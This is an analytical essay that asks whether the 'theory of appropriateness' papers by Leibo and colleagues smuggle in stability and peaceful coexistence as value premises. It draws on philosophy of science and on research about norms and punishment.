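# Are stability and peaceful coexistence hidden values in theories that describe social norms?

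## What is the appropriateness framework, and what is in dispute?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to act as people want. In its simplest form, the problem involves one person with an intention and one machine that should carry it out. For a whole society, the problem is harder even to state, because people want different things. A common answer is that AI should serve "human values", meaning goals that people share, or would share if they had the time and information to think them through.

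Joel Leibo, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and co-authors mostly from the same company think this answer starts in the wrong place. They would rather have AI systems follow the norms that already let people who disagree live alongside one another. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) sets out a theory of how such norms work among humans and draws some consequences for chatbots. They use "appropriateness" to mean what a group's shared norms and expectations encourage or discourage in a given situation. A few months later, in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), speaking for themselves and not for Google DeepMind, presented the appropriateness framework as a rival to alignment. *A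 Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, an index to the series, sorts the papers into those about humans and those about machines. The dispute is largely about the step from the study of humans to the advice about machines.

### Disagreement that does not go away

Leibo and his co-authors reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational agents would come to agree on one ethics under ideal conditions, with ample time and information and no bias or coercion. They find its purest form in a 2004 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The essay includes a story about religious fundamentalists who are about to build such an AI and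 stop to imagine an atheist in their position. By the end, both parties accept each other's arguments and refrain from imposing their own morality. Leibo and his co-authors object that this view reduces every moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that one's better self would disown.

Leibo and colleagues deliberately call rational convergence an "axiom". Euclid's parallel postulate yields the geometry of a flat plane, and replacing it with another postulate yields a different geometry that is just as consistent. They suspect that one can similarly drop rational convergence and still have a workable account of AI safety and ethics. Their empirical reason for dropping it is that some disagreements persist however much education, information or time people have. For example, one society thinks of fairness as equal shares, another as shares according to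 need, and others tie it to effort or rank. Each conception brings its own economic arrangements and ways of settling disputes. Leibo and colleagues grant that better information and discussion can resolve some disagreements, which is in slight tension with their statement elsewhere in the paper that they will not assume convergence for any kind of question, including factual ones. Their working position is still fairly clear, which is to treat deep disagreement over values as permanent and plan for it.

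Without the assumption of convergence, "How do we align AI with human values?" looks like a bad question because it presupposes one coherent set of values to find and encode. The authors replace it with an older question, "How can we live together?"

The new question rests on a view of society that Leibo (2025) presented in a talk at MIT, *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He described a society as a stable group that may contain a great deal of disagreement, and contrasted this with the view, more usual among people who study AI risk, that a society ultimately has some shared goal. On his view, courts, parliaments and a shared sense of what is appropriate keep the group from falling apart. Members of a legislature, for example, may disagree about nearly every issue and can still debate and pass laws, so long as they follow the chamber's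 rules and precedents.

Leibo and colleagues also borrow a distinction from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. A thick morality is the full moral system of a particular culture, including who deserves what, which colour to wear to a funeral, and whether to take a hat off or put one on when entering a temple. A thin morality consists of the few general principles that people say hold across cultures, such as preventing harm. Walzer, as they read him, thinks that thick morality comes first, rather than being built on a foundation of thin principles. On this view, people learn their thick morality as a whole, feel breaches of its local customs as keenly as breaches of its supposedly universal core, and can't easily tell the two apart. Leibo and colleagues therefore argue in the 2025 paper that engineers who try to build in only thin principles will bring along assumptions from their own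 thick tradition. If that is right, the same difficulty applies to any short list of universal values that a defender of the framework might want to write.

### From convention to norm

The theory of norms starts from a model of a single person. Leibo and colleagues treat people as if each had something like a large language model in their head. The person takes in the current situation and relevant memories, then completes the pattern with an action. Often this means answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" Leibo and colleagues want the model judged by its usefulness, and say they are making no claim about what humans really are. They build on it to define first conventions, then sanctions, then norms.

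The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. For example, people in English-speaking countries say "hello" when they answer the phone. Another word would work equally well, and if everyone else switched to it, each speaker would have a reason to switch too. Red and green at Christmas work the same way. The definition excludes techniques that people copy because they produce better results.

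The 2024 paper makes this precise with a thought experiment about memory. Write $p(a \mid o, m)$ for the probability that a person with memories $m$ responds to a situation $o$ with action $a$. Now edit the memories. Wherever somebody responded to such a situation with $a$, substitute a different action $a'$, and call the result $m'$. The person is sensitive to convention if two things hold:

$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m)$$

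$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a' \mid o, m')$$

The first inequality means that the old action has become less likely than it was, and the second that the substitute is now more likely than the old action. In the paper's example, a person whose every memory of "hello" turned into "duck duck duck" would begin greeting people with "duck duck duck". The fuller version of the definition adds the condition that the new action becomes more likely as the share of changed memories grows. This condition represents the weight of precedent, and it explains why one person acting alone can disrupt a convention but cannot replace it, while a large enough group can. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, which the paper cites, a minority that held to its own convention brought the whole group over once it passed about a quarter of the members.

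A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. The term covers praise as well as frowns, car horns, gossip and prison sentences. The formal test resembles the one for conventions. If a record that somebody did $a$ and somebody else disapproved is added to a person's memories, the probability that this person does $a$ goes down.

The disapproval need not reach its target to have an effect. When people complain to their friends about something a president did, the conversation slightly changes everyone's idea of how a president should behave, even though the president never hears of it and none of the friends will ever hold the office. Leibo uses this case to distinguish his theory from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards and punishments for its own actions. In his account, people learn what anyone in a given role should do, even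 if they don't occupy that role themselves.

Together, these two ideas define a norm as behaviour that people encourage, or whose opposite they discourage, through a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctioning. Not littering in parks is a norm because strangers disapprove of littering, and they do so partly because others do. The sanctioning has to be conventional, but the behaviour itself does not. Skilled woodworking is not a convention, because a carpenter makes sound joints to keep them from failing, but it can still be a norm if people generally praise it. Matching nuts to bolts of the same gauge is a convention but not a norm, since precedent fixes the gauge and nobody needs to scold anyone about it. Driving on the correct side of the road is both.

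Appropriateness is a wider term than "norm", which Leibo and colleagues reserve for conduct among strangers. Families and friends develop their own expectations, such as taking turns to pay for dinner. Some norms are explicit, like laws and proverbs. Others are hard to put into words, like how close to stand to someone during a conversation, though people readily notice when someone gets it wrong. Leibo and colleagues want to use the framework to explain five general facts about appropriateness: it depends on context, it is arbitrary in the sense that a group could have settled on something else, people mostly act on it without thinking, it sometimes changes fast, and sanctions support it.

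*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), the most recent full statement of the framework, keeps the same five facts and extends the idea by treating standards of good reasoning as norms that also vary with culture. The definitions do not require a norm to be good. The 2024 paper mentions slavery as an order whose practices people once considered appropriate.

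### One model, two applications

Suppose a phone has two apps, one labelled as a comedy-writing assistant and the other as technical support for customers, and the same language model runs behind both, so either app could do everything the other does. The user's choice of app still matters, because someone who opens the comedy app has accepted a looser set of norms. If that person complains about a crude joke, it is fair to ask why they opened it. The same joke from the customer-support app would be a failure.

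Leibo and colleagues conclude that a single standard of conduct for all AI systems would be a mistake. Designers who don't know whether their system is talking to one person in a library or a crowd in a casino have to make it behave acceptably in the strictest setting, so it sounds like a bland corporate representative everywhere. Leibo and colleagues accept that one model might master every task, but they still argue for specialised systems on grounds of appropriateness. When a chatbot offends, they would describe the failure as behaviour inappropriate to its context rather than as misalignment.

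From here Leibo and colleagues arrive at four design principles:

- Contextual grounding. An AI system should have rich information about where it is operating, beyond the conversation itself: the region, the social roles of those involved, current events, even the time of day and local holidays. The authors admit that much of this is personal data, and pair the proposal with safeguards such as processing on the user's own device.
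- Community customization. Different communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within the constraints of the wider society.
- Continual adaptation. Systems should go on learning from approval and disapproval after release, because norms change. The obvious hazard is Tay, a chatbot that a coordinated group of users taught to speak offensively. With that case in mind, the 2024 paper recommends checking whether users are trustworthy guides to a norm, and testing a newly learned norm before putting it into effect.
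- Polycentric governance. The term comes from the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and other common resources. Authority over what counts as appropriate should lie with many overlapping bodies, from users and app developers to platforms and regulators, each with a defined role. The company that supplies the underlying model would keep basic safety guardrails in place while others adapt it to their own setting.

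The 2025 paper argues for building AI this way partly to make better chatbots, but mainly to prevent conflict. AI that violates local norms can erode trust, provoke a backlash and set groups against each other. The paper assumes that some mismatch between AI systems and human wishes will always remain, and asks how to keep it from "engendering violent social instability". It also aims for what it calls collective flourishing, meaning cooperation, adaptation and innovation that benefit a society as a whole, and it describes stable coexistence as a precondition for this.

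### Facts, values and three kinds of stability

An account of how norms work is a different sort of thing from a proposal for how to build AI, as an example from the 2024 paper shows. The speed limit on one road is 65 miles per hour, but drivers there expect 75 and may honk at anyone slower. That is a descriptive claim, a claim about how things are or work. "You ought to drive at 75 here" is a normative claim, a claim about what is good or what someone ought to do. It doesn't follow from facts about traffic alone. The argument also needs a value premise, which is a normative claim that an argument needs in order to reach a recommendation, such as "you ought to fit in with the drivers around you". A driver who starts instead from "you ought to obey the law" can accept every fact about the road and conclude that 65 is the right speed.

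Leibo and colleagues use the word "normative" in a way that is easy to misread. They call behaviour normative when people encourage it through sanctions. In that sense, "driving at 75 is normative on this road" is a descriptive claim, and a visitor who thinks speeding is wrong could agree with it.

"Stability" is just as slippery, because it can stand for at least three things.

Stability can mean that a norm persists. The authors conjecture that a population with established norms will tend to keep them, because each act of disapproval discourages the offence and adds to the precedent for disapproving. The habit of scolding people who litter sustains itself this way. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it, and they also describe norms that collapsed quickly.

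Stability can mean that institutions endure. A court is stable in this sense when the losing side accepts the ruling and returns to the same court next time. People may do so because they think the process is legitimate, but Leibo and colleagues also list coercion, self-interest and inertia as reasons an institution can last.

Stability can also have a third meaning, the absence of violent conflict. When a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, the two sides may never agree, but the situation is stable in this sense if they pursue the dispute through lawsuits and elections without violence.

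A society can have one of these without the others. The Turkana, a nomadic herding people in northwest Kenya, periodically raid other groups for cattle. They have no central authority to conscript anyone, so raiding parties form informally, and norms of bravery keep men taking part. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd, whose study Leibo and colleagues discuss, told Turkana participants stories about a warrior who failed his side through either cowardice or lack of skill. They asked which responses participants would endorse, such as criticizing him, refusing to lend him an animal, or not letting a daughter marry him. Participants endorsed these more often for the coward. Their answers are decent evidence that the norm exists and that people are ready to enforce it, though they don't show how often real cowards are punished in these ways. The norm contributes to the violence by helping to supply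 raiders, so evidence that a norm is stable is not evidence of peace. Anyone who recommends protecting "stability" therefore needs to say which of the three they mean.

Leibo and his co-authors hold that AI can take guidance from the norms and institutions that already let people with lasting disagreements live together, so nobody first has to settle whose values are correct. Critics can reply that designing AI for stability and peaceful coexistence ranks those goods above others that people care about, and that this ranking is itself a choice of values.

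## Do the authors describe, or do they recommend?

Leibo and his co-authors both explain how norms work among humans and advise people who build and govern AI. They never claim, where they set out their aims, that the theory only describes. Critics who suspect them of passing off advice as neutral science therefore have to look at how they get from the explanation to the advice, and how much they admit in doing so.

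### Stated aims

In the introduction to the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues state two aims. One is "a basic science objective", to explain appropriateness in humans. The other is the practical aim of getting AI systems to act and speak appropriately in as many contexts as possible, including rare ones.

In the closing discussion they go further and write that AI creates "an imperative for cognitive science as a discipline to take on a normative role". "Normative" has its everyday meaning here, not their technical one about sanctions. They compare this role to that of economics and climate science, where researchers work out how best to grow the economy or protect the environment. An economist can measure growth without approving of it, but one who advises a government on how to achieve it usually assumes growth is worth having.

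They then add that they have "mostly refrained from giving specific recommendations", and they summarise the paper's reasoning in three steps. The first is that humans represent appropriateness in a particular way, and the second is that it therefore has certain properties in society. The third, the only one that contains "should", is that people should therefore take certain issues into account when they build, deploy and govern generative AI.

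The 2025 quilt paper is advocacy throughout. Leibo and colleagues recommend the four design principles in the abstract and end by suggesting where alignment researchers should look for inspiration.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) come closest to disclaiming any recommendation. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* asks which rights and responsibilities societies might usefully attach to AI agents. They think science should explain what leads communities to treat something as a person, and they say they never claim that an AI meeting some list of criteria ought to count as one. They refuse to derive an AI's status from its nature, but they are willing to recommend giving it a status for practical reasons.

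The 2026 paper is nearly all explanation and offers no design principles for AI. Leibo and colleagues compare their theory with rational-choice theories, which explain behaviour as the pursuit of the highest reward or utility, and argue that theirs explains the same data with fewer assumptions. They also point out that a language model trained only on text from 1950 would absorb very different norms about gender and authority than one trained on text from 2025. The theory explains both sets of norms in the same way and gives no reason to prefer either.

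We can sort the authors' statements into four kinds. A descriptive statement reports how norms or societies are. A functional statement reports what norms do for a group. A conditional statement tells people what would help if they had a certain goal. A recommending statement tells people what to do or calls something desirable.

| Kind | Quotation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "misalignment is an inherent characteristic of society" | Leibo and colleagues, 2024 |
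| Descriptive | "no requirement for conventions and norms to be fair or efficient" | Leibo and colleagues, 2026 |
| Functional | "culturally evolved conflict resolution technology" | Leibo and colleagues, 2024 |
| Functional | "address fundamental problems of coexistence and cooperation within a society" | Leibo and colleagues, 2026 |
| Conditional | "graded by their usefulness in helping achieve that goal" | Leibo and colleagues, 2024 |
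| Conditional | "would be helpful for overall collective flourishing" | Leibo and colleagues, 2024 |
| Recommending | "both desirable and urgent" | Leibo and colleagues, 2025 |
| Recommending | "can, and should, be debated and altered based on its practical consequences" | Leibo and colleagues, 2025 |

The quotation about flourishing is a conditional statement, so someone can agree with it without caring whether a society flourishes. Walzer hypothesized that people with more complex social identities find common ground more easily with those they disagree with. If he is right, making it easy to found and join companies, churches and movements would help a society flourish.

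### Where the argument needs a value

In the quilt paper, Leibo and colleagues "proceed from the core assumption" that stable human coexistence depends on social technologies (their name for conventions, norms and institutions) and not on people coming to share values. Taken literally, this is a claim about what causes coexistence, not about whether coexistence is good. But they add a value judgment in a parenthesis in the same sentence, where they call coexistence "a precondition for flourishing".

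They do not lay their argument out in steps, but one can reconstruct it:

1. Some disagreements about values will last, however much education, information or time people have.
2. People who disagree in this way manage to live together through conventions, norms and institutions, without first agreeing on values.
3. AI systems that ignore the norms of their setting can provoke resistance, erode trust and destabilise those institutions, in the worst case to the point of violence.
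4. AI systems built on the four design principles would do this less than AI systems aligned to a single set of values.
5. **Value premise:** It is good for groups to live together without violence and to keep the institutions that let them do so, and this is important enough to guide the design of AI when other goods compete with it.
6. Therefore, people who build and govern AI should adopt the four design principles.

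The first four steps are factual claims, and the fourth is probably the shakiest. Leibo and colleagues support it with reasoning and examples, such as the comedy app and the support app, but they don't compare AI systems built in the two ways. A good experiment could settle much of the fourth step, but no experiment could establish the fifth.

The argument needs step 5 because someone could accept everything before it and still reject the conclusion. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues point out that under some authoritarian governments it is inappropriate to talk about politics, which keeps people from finding out how many others dislike the regime. Suppose a chatbot in such a country politely changes the subject whenever politics comes up. A dissident could agree that disagreement is permanent, that norms hold the country together, and that replacing this chatbot with one that discussed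 politics would lead to unrest, but still want the replacement. The dissident hasn't got any facts wrong, but thinks that some things matter more than avoiding unrest.

Step 5 has two parts, and the first is easier to accept. Almost everyone agrees that, other things being equal, it is good when groups don't kill each other. But this gives developers only some reason to adopt the four principles. Concluding that they should adopt them also requires the second part, about what happens when peace competes with other goods, which the dissident disputes.

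Leibo and colleagues also argue, more practically, that the world needs stable conditions to develop and govern advanced AI carefully. This makes stability a means, so the argument may well persuade people who would not put peace first for its own sake. But it still depends on the value judgment that careful AI development is worth what must be given up to keep things stable.

The authors could do without step 5 if they settled for a conditional conclusion, that anyone who wants groups to live together without violence should build AI on the four principles. Engineering handbooks work this way. An engineer can use a table of beam strengths to work out what will hold up a roof, but not to decide whether the building should exist. A conditional conclusion would be perfectly respectable, but it would not justify calling the change of approach "desirable and urgent" without a further claim about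 what people want or ought to want.

### What norms do and whether it is good

The philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morality begin with statements about what is and move, without notice, to statements about what ought to be. He asked them to explain how the second kind of statement follows from the first. The usual lesson is that nobody can validly derive a conclusion about what people ought to do from purely factual premises. The factual steps are therefore not enough on their own, but they are still relevant to ethics, since step 4 would matter a great deal to anyone who already accepted step 5.

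The summary at the end of the 2024 paper goes from how humans represent appropriateness to what people should take into account, which is the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume complained about. A charitable reader will fill the gap with something like "and we want AI to fit into society without doing harm". The authors probably had this in mind, but it is a value premise, even if hardly anybody would dispute it until "harm" had to be defined.

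The difference between describing and recommending is easiest to miss in functional statements, because they seem to be about both facts and purposes. When Leibo and colleagues call appropriateness a "conflict resolution technology", the phrase suggests a useful tool, and people generally approve of useful tools. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, analyzed this kind of statement in "The Logic of Functional Analysis" (1959). A beating heart circulates the blood and also makes a thumping noise, yet biologists say that its function is to circulate the blood, because that effect keeps the animal in working order. Hempel argued that a functional claim has little testable content until someone specifies what counts as "working order".

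Norms have many effects too. In a footnote to the personhood paper, after describing norms as technologies for coexistence and cooperation, Leibo and colleagues add that norms do "much else too", and that many have nothing to do with cooperation. To single out conflict resolution as their function, one needs a standard for a society in working order, such as "its members settle disputes without violence". Given that standard, the functional claim is a factual one that researchers can test. But the standard doesn't show that a society in working order deserves to stay that way. A slave-holding society might settle most of its disputes without open fighting because its norms of deference were so effective, and a historian could describe the function of those norms accurately while finding the arrangement appalling.

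Hempel also pointed out that different things can serve the same function. If an animal needs to move blood around, something must do it, but it need not be a heart. Leibo and colleagues give a good example from forecasting. One community trains its members to put probabilities on their beliefs and revise them when new evidence comes in. Another sets up prediction markets, where bad forecasters lose money to good ones. Both communities want accurate predictions, but they cultivate quite different norms.

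The same presumably goes for keeping the peace. Compromise can do it, but so can separating hostile groups or having a police force that frightens everybody. A society's need to contain conflict doesn't give anyone a reason to choose community customization and polycentric governance over the frightening police force. The authors clearly prefer the former, so they must be relying on something besides the function of containing conflict.

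This is not an objection to studying what norms do. Leibo and colleagues know that norms can do harm, and it is an empirical question whether norms tend to keep the peace or just preserve whatever is already in place. But even a complete answer to that question would not affect step 5.

### Words that measure and words that approve

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, distinguished characterizing judgements, which are about how far something fits a description, from appraising judgements, which express approval or disapproval of it. In his example, a physiologist who finds that an animal has too few red blood cells for its kind can judge that it is anaemic. This characterizing judgement takes expertise, but it doesn't require an opinion about whether anaemia is bad. Most people do think it's bad, so calling an animal "anaemic" tends to imply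 the appraisal too. Nagel thought that scientists could keep the two kinds of judgement apart if they took care.

"Stability" passes this test fairly well, because a researcher can describe it in each of its three senses without approving of it. Surveys can show whether people still disapprove of littering, court records can show whether losing parties obey rulings, and researchers can count deaths in political violence. The value judgment comes from the words around it. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues write about the "health" of conflict resolution mechanisms, and in the quilt paper they worry about AI that tears the social fabric. This language makes stability sound good in a way that reporting "the losing side obeyed the ruling" does not.

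"Flourishing" is harder to analyze. In both papers the authors insist that living together "goes beyond simply achieving a stable state of peace with minimal conflict", so it would be unfair to say they value only peace. They also want cooperation, adaptation, innovation and growth, each of which can be measured at least roughly. But they want the innovations to benefit society as a whole, and "benefit" is an evaluative word. "Flourishing" is evaluative too, since it would be odd to say that a society was flourishing and that this was bad.

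"AI should help societies flourish" sounds like something everybody could accept, but it becomes more contentious when "flourish" is replaced with its definition: "AI should help societies cooperate, adapt, innovate and grow." A religious community that wants to hand its way of life on unchanged might welcome the cooperation but not want the innovation. This is slightly awkward for a framework built on the idea that communities differ about how to live. By going beyond peace, the authors avoid an overly thin ideal, but they also commit themselves to more values than peace alone would have required.

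Leibo and colleagues make their clearest appraisal in a section heading of the 2024 paper, "Pathological appropriateness", yet nothing in their theory would make a norm pathological. Under their definition, a behaviour is a norm if people encourage it through a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctioning, which covers the norm against discussing politics under a dictator as well as the norm against littering. Calling a norm pathological, like calling a condition a disease, requires an idea of how things should go.

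The authors sometimes rely on the idea of collective flourishing. They object to the silence under authoritarian rule because it damages flourishing in the long run, and they note that appropriateness may help a group locally while doing harm on a regional or global scale. But this idea doesn't cover all their cases. They cite research by Linda Babcock and colleagues on tasks that somebody has to do but that bring little reward. Women volunteer for such tasks more often than men, people ask them more often, and they say yes more often. Shortly before, the authors had praised some of these tasks, like doing one's share of administrative work, as examples where the appropriate thing is also good for the group.

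The norm in this example does what a cooperative norm should do. The work gets done, and there may be very little open conflict about it. But the burden falls more on women, which is unfair. Unfair burdens may also reduce flourishing eventually, as talented people waste their time and resentment builds up. The authors don't make their complaint depend on that, though, and most readers wouldn't either. The arrangement would still be unfair even if it greatly increased innovation.

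Leibo and colleagues deny that any objective "view from nowhere" could match what is appropriate to what is morally good. They can still consistently call some norms pathological, as long as they judge from a particular standpoint. They write that people now see slavery as morally abhorrent, which ties the judgement to a particular time and particular people. Presumably they would accept that "pathological" expresses their own appraisal, based on the morality of the culture they live in. But then that appraisal includes fairness as well as peace and flourishing, and fairness is not among the four design principles.

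### Useful for what?

Leibo and his co-authors have a serious reply to this. They are pragmatists in the tradition of the philosopher Richard Rorty. In a footnote to the 2024 paper, they say that they don't regard any way of talking as a description of how humans "really are", and that "A theory can only be judged by its usefulness". In the quilt paper they also reject, in important ways, the distinction between fact and opinion. From this point of view, Hume's complaint seems to rest on a philosophy they have given up, because if no statement simply reports how things are, it makes little sense to ask how anyone gets from such statements to values.

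Even if they are right about that, the value premise remains, because something can only be useful for a purpose. Leibo and colleagues say this themselves in the personhood paper, where the pragmatist asks of a proposition "whether it is useful for some purpose". We therefore have to specify the purpose before we can assess the claim "this theory is useful".

The examples in that paper show how much depends on whom an arrangement is useful for. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and treat it as the defendant, though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. Ships can do enormous harm while their owners are far away, perhaps hidden behind shell companies. If no owner turns up to pay the claim, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold. Leibo and colleagues suggest that something similar might work for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its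 owner dies. If it caused harm, a court could seize its funds. This is useful for people with a claim for damages, but it might not seem useful to a merchant whose cargo is sold because of somebody else's collision.

They also discuss the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle. The law recognises the river as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people. The authors regard this as a practical way to improve governance where two legal traditions meet, which has little in common with the purpose of arresting a ship.

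The theory of appropriateness has at least two possible uses. In the 2026 paper, it is useful for explaining five facts about norms without assuming that people maximise anything, and in the quilt paper, it is useful for preventing violent instability. A theory could be excellent for explaining norms and a poor guide to preventing violence, or the other way round. In their comparison with geometry, Leibo and colleagues note that a theory of the plane is no good for describing the surface of a sphere. We therefore need to know what a theory is meant to do before we can judge whether it is useful.

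Leibo and colleagues' model of the mind illustrates the same problem. They treat a person as a language model and imagine giving it the text "The goal is to maximize quarterly profits", followed by a request for the most effective action. The model completes the pattern with a profitable action. If the text contained a different goal, the model would produce a different action. This mechanism may explain how a goal shapes what people do, and how they pick up goals from their surroundings, but it doesn't settle which goal anyone ought to have.

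A further difficulty comes from the framework itself. When Leibo and colleagues discuss grading norms by their usefulness, they begin with a community that "has a particular goal". Forecasters, for example, want accurate predictions, so one can rank their norms by how much each improves accuracy. But the appropriateness framework starts from the idea that a society as a whole has no shared goal. If so, one can't grade a society's norms this way.

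The authors could say that coexistence is the exception, the one thing that nearly everybody in a society wants. This might be true, since people could want peace for incompatible reasons. But it would be an empirical claim, and the authors would need to show that it holds for the groups that gain from conflict as well as for those that suffer from it. It would also resemble the thin common value that they tell alignment researchers to stop searching for. More simply, they could say that coexistence is their own goal, which is a value premise, and invite others to share it.

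The choice of purpose makes a practical difference, which is the test pragmatists apply, following William James. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues imagine a law that requires chatbots to chide users for rude speech in order to make the whole population more polite. Anyone whose only purpose was to reduce conflict would have to count the added politeness in the law's favour. The authors call the law "relatively dystopian" for liberal democracies like their own. They grant that other societies might not see it so negatively, and they cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks that elected governments may legitimately try to change norms when nobody loses by it. But they can't set aside their intuitions about government overreach, which they attribute to their own society's strong implicit norms, and they suggest looking for ways to make such tinkering harder. Their concern for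 liberty outweighs whatever peace the law might bring, and "usefulness" alone could not have decided the matter.

A pragmatist may answer that purposes have no deeper foundation either, and that people just have them. Even if so, a premise doesn't need a foundation, and the authors can hold that peace is worth protecting without holding that this is a timeless truth.

According to Leibo and colleagues, people who call something moral convey that the community approves of it, and claim that the norm in question is very important and applies widely. On their account, moral talk is a kind of sanction, so calling a new approach to AI "desirable and urgent" is an attempt to establish a norm among AI developers. It can't merely be a description of a norm that developers already have, because then there would have been no need to write the paper.

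### Hidden, assumed or stated?

Leibo and colleagues openly treat peaceful coexistence as good in both papers. In the 2024 paper, they write that "One bad outcome we must try to avoid is conflict", meaning conflict between groups that like a decision about a shared AI system and groups that don't. Another bad outcome they name is that the losing groups become alienated. In the quilt paper, they say that their approach is, at its core, about preventing the instability that arises when conflict spirals out of control.

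The authors' main assumption is that peace is important enough to guide design when it competes with other goods. Their reason, given in parentheses, is that peace is a precondition for flourishing. That brief remark doesn't settle whether a value takes priority over others because they depend on it.

Leibo and colleagues object to the search for one correct set of values partly because it "risks becoming coercive". Yet they also list coercion among the things that keep societies stable, and their example is the federal government's enforcement of school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*. If stability were all that mattered, coercion would count against a proposal only when it made society less stable. So the objection needs another premise, perhaps that no group should impose its values on others without a very good reason. Like the concern for fairness in the case of women's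 unrewarded work, this premise shapes the authors' judgements but doesn't appear in their statement of the framework. If any of their values are hidden, it is these rather than peace, though "unlisted" would be a fairer word, since the authors don't try to conceal them.

Leibo and colleagues expect more openness from other people than from themselves. When AI safety researchers say that the goal is to prevent human extinction, they reply that anyone who defines this goal clearly enough to act on has to choose between particular values, such as which near-term sacrifices are acceptable and which aspects of human life must be preserved. Defining "living together without violence" also requires such choices, beginning with how much injustice people should put up with for the sake of it.

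## Do norms serve peace, or do they preserve whatever is in place?

According to step 2 of the reconstructed argument, people with lasting disagreements manage to live together through conventions, norms and institutions. This is a factual claim, and it is sometimes clearly true. But the mechanisms that keep a peaceful norm in place seem to work about as well for pointless or unfair norms.

### Norms that keep the peace

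Some of the best evidence for step 2 comes from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which Leibo and colleagues cite. In one of her cases, the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers were competing in the early 1970s, sometimes violently, for the best places to set their nets. Over the next decade or so, members of the local cooperative worked out a rota by trial and error. Each September they list the fishers and the fishing sites and draw lots for starting places. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the migrating fish.

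The rota needs little policing. If a fisher finds another boat at a good site on his day, he will defend his turn and the others will back him up. Ostrom reports that the fishers settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse. A norm backed by sanctions largely replaced fighting, and the fishers didn't have to agree about much else. Ostrom also describes other Turkish fisheries whose users never established a similar system, so Alanya is evidence that norms can keep the peace, but not of how often they do.

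The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit explained why people might need norms of this kind in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), which Leibo and colleagues also cite. She imagines two soldiers, each with a mortar at a separate outpost. If both stay, they have a fair chance of holding off the enemy and surviving. If one runs, he escapes and the other dies. If both run, the enemy breaks through and captures them. Each soldier does better by running, whatever the other does, so both run and end up worse off than if they had stayed. A norm of military honour can keep both at their posts by making it shameful to run.

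Laboratory experiments show something similar with money. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes a game in which Simon Gächter gave each player 20 tokens to keep or invest. Each invested token was worth half a token to every player, so investing helped the group but left the investor half a token worse off. In some games, players could give up one of their own tokens to make another player lose three. In ten-round games, players who could punish others invested about 3.6 tokens more than players who couldn't, and in fifty-round games they invested 9.6 more.

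More cooperation doesn't always leave people richer, however, because punishment is expensive for everyone involved. National Geographic's *Winners don't punish* reports that in a similar study in 16 cities, players cooperated more when they could punish each other, but in 13 of the 16 groups they earned less on average. Gächter's results suggest that this may partly depend on the length of the game, since the threat of punishment has more time to raise earnings in a long one.

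There is decent support for the idea that norms help people cooperate and avoid fights. But in her book, Ullmann-Margalit analyzes not only norms that solve problems like the soldiers' but also what she calls norms of partiality, which protect the position of whoever is already better off. Her example is a society where property is unequally distributed. Its norms of ownership secure the advantage of those who have more, though they might well prevent fights too.

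### Sanctions for any rule at all

If punishing someone leaves the punisher worse off, it is puzzling that anyone does it. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), people who punish offenders provide a public good, and people who obey the rule but don't punish can exploit those who do. One would expect the punishers to do worse than everyone else and gradually disappear.

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, offered a solution whose drawback is in the title. They considered people they call moralists, who obey a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. Suppose that obeying the rule costs a person $c$, and that a rule-breaker can expect to lose $p$ through punishment. A selfish person will obey as long as

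$$p > c$$

The same reasoning applies to punishing. If selfish people would lose less by punishing a rule-breaker than by being penalized for letting him off, they will punish too. Once nearly everyone obeys, there is hardly anyone left to punish, so moralists lose very little by being committed to punishing.

This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the rule benefits the group. A rule requiring people to wear a tie or, in another of Boyd and Richerson's examples, to eat the brains of their dead relatives would be just as secure as one requiring them to share food. This is a mathematical result about what can persist once moralists are common, so it doesn't imply that harmful norms are as frequent as useful ones. But it does mean that we can't infer from a norm's survival that it benefits anyone.

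Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Leibo and colleagues, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), tested how learning agents cope with pointless rules. They trained populations of 12 agents, with 8 at a time foraging for coloured berries in a simulated world. Each berry was worth 4 points, but the pink ones were poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent ate a pink berry, every further berry it ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry had caused the harm.

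Agents could also zap each other with a beam. Normally, the agent using it lost 20 points and its target lost 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. In the second, eating a pink berry was taboo, and an agent that zapped an offender earned 15 points instead of losing 20. The third added a taboo on a second kind of berry that was harmless, which the researchers call a "silly rule".

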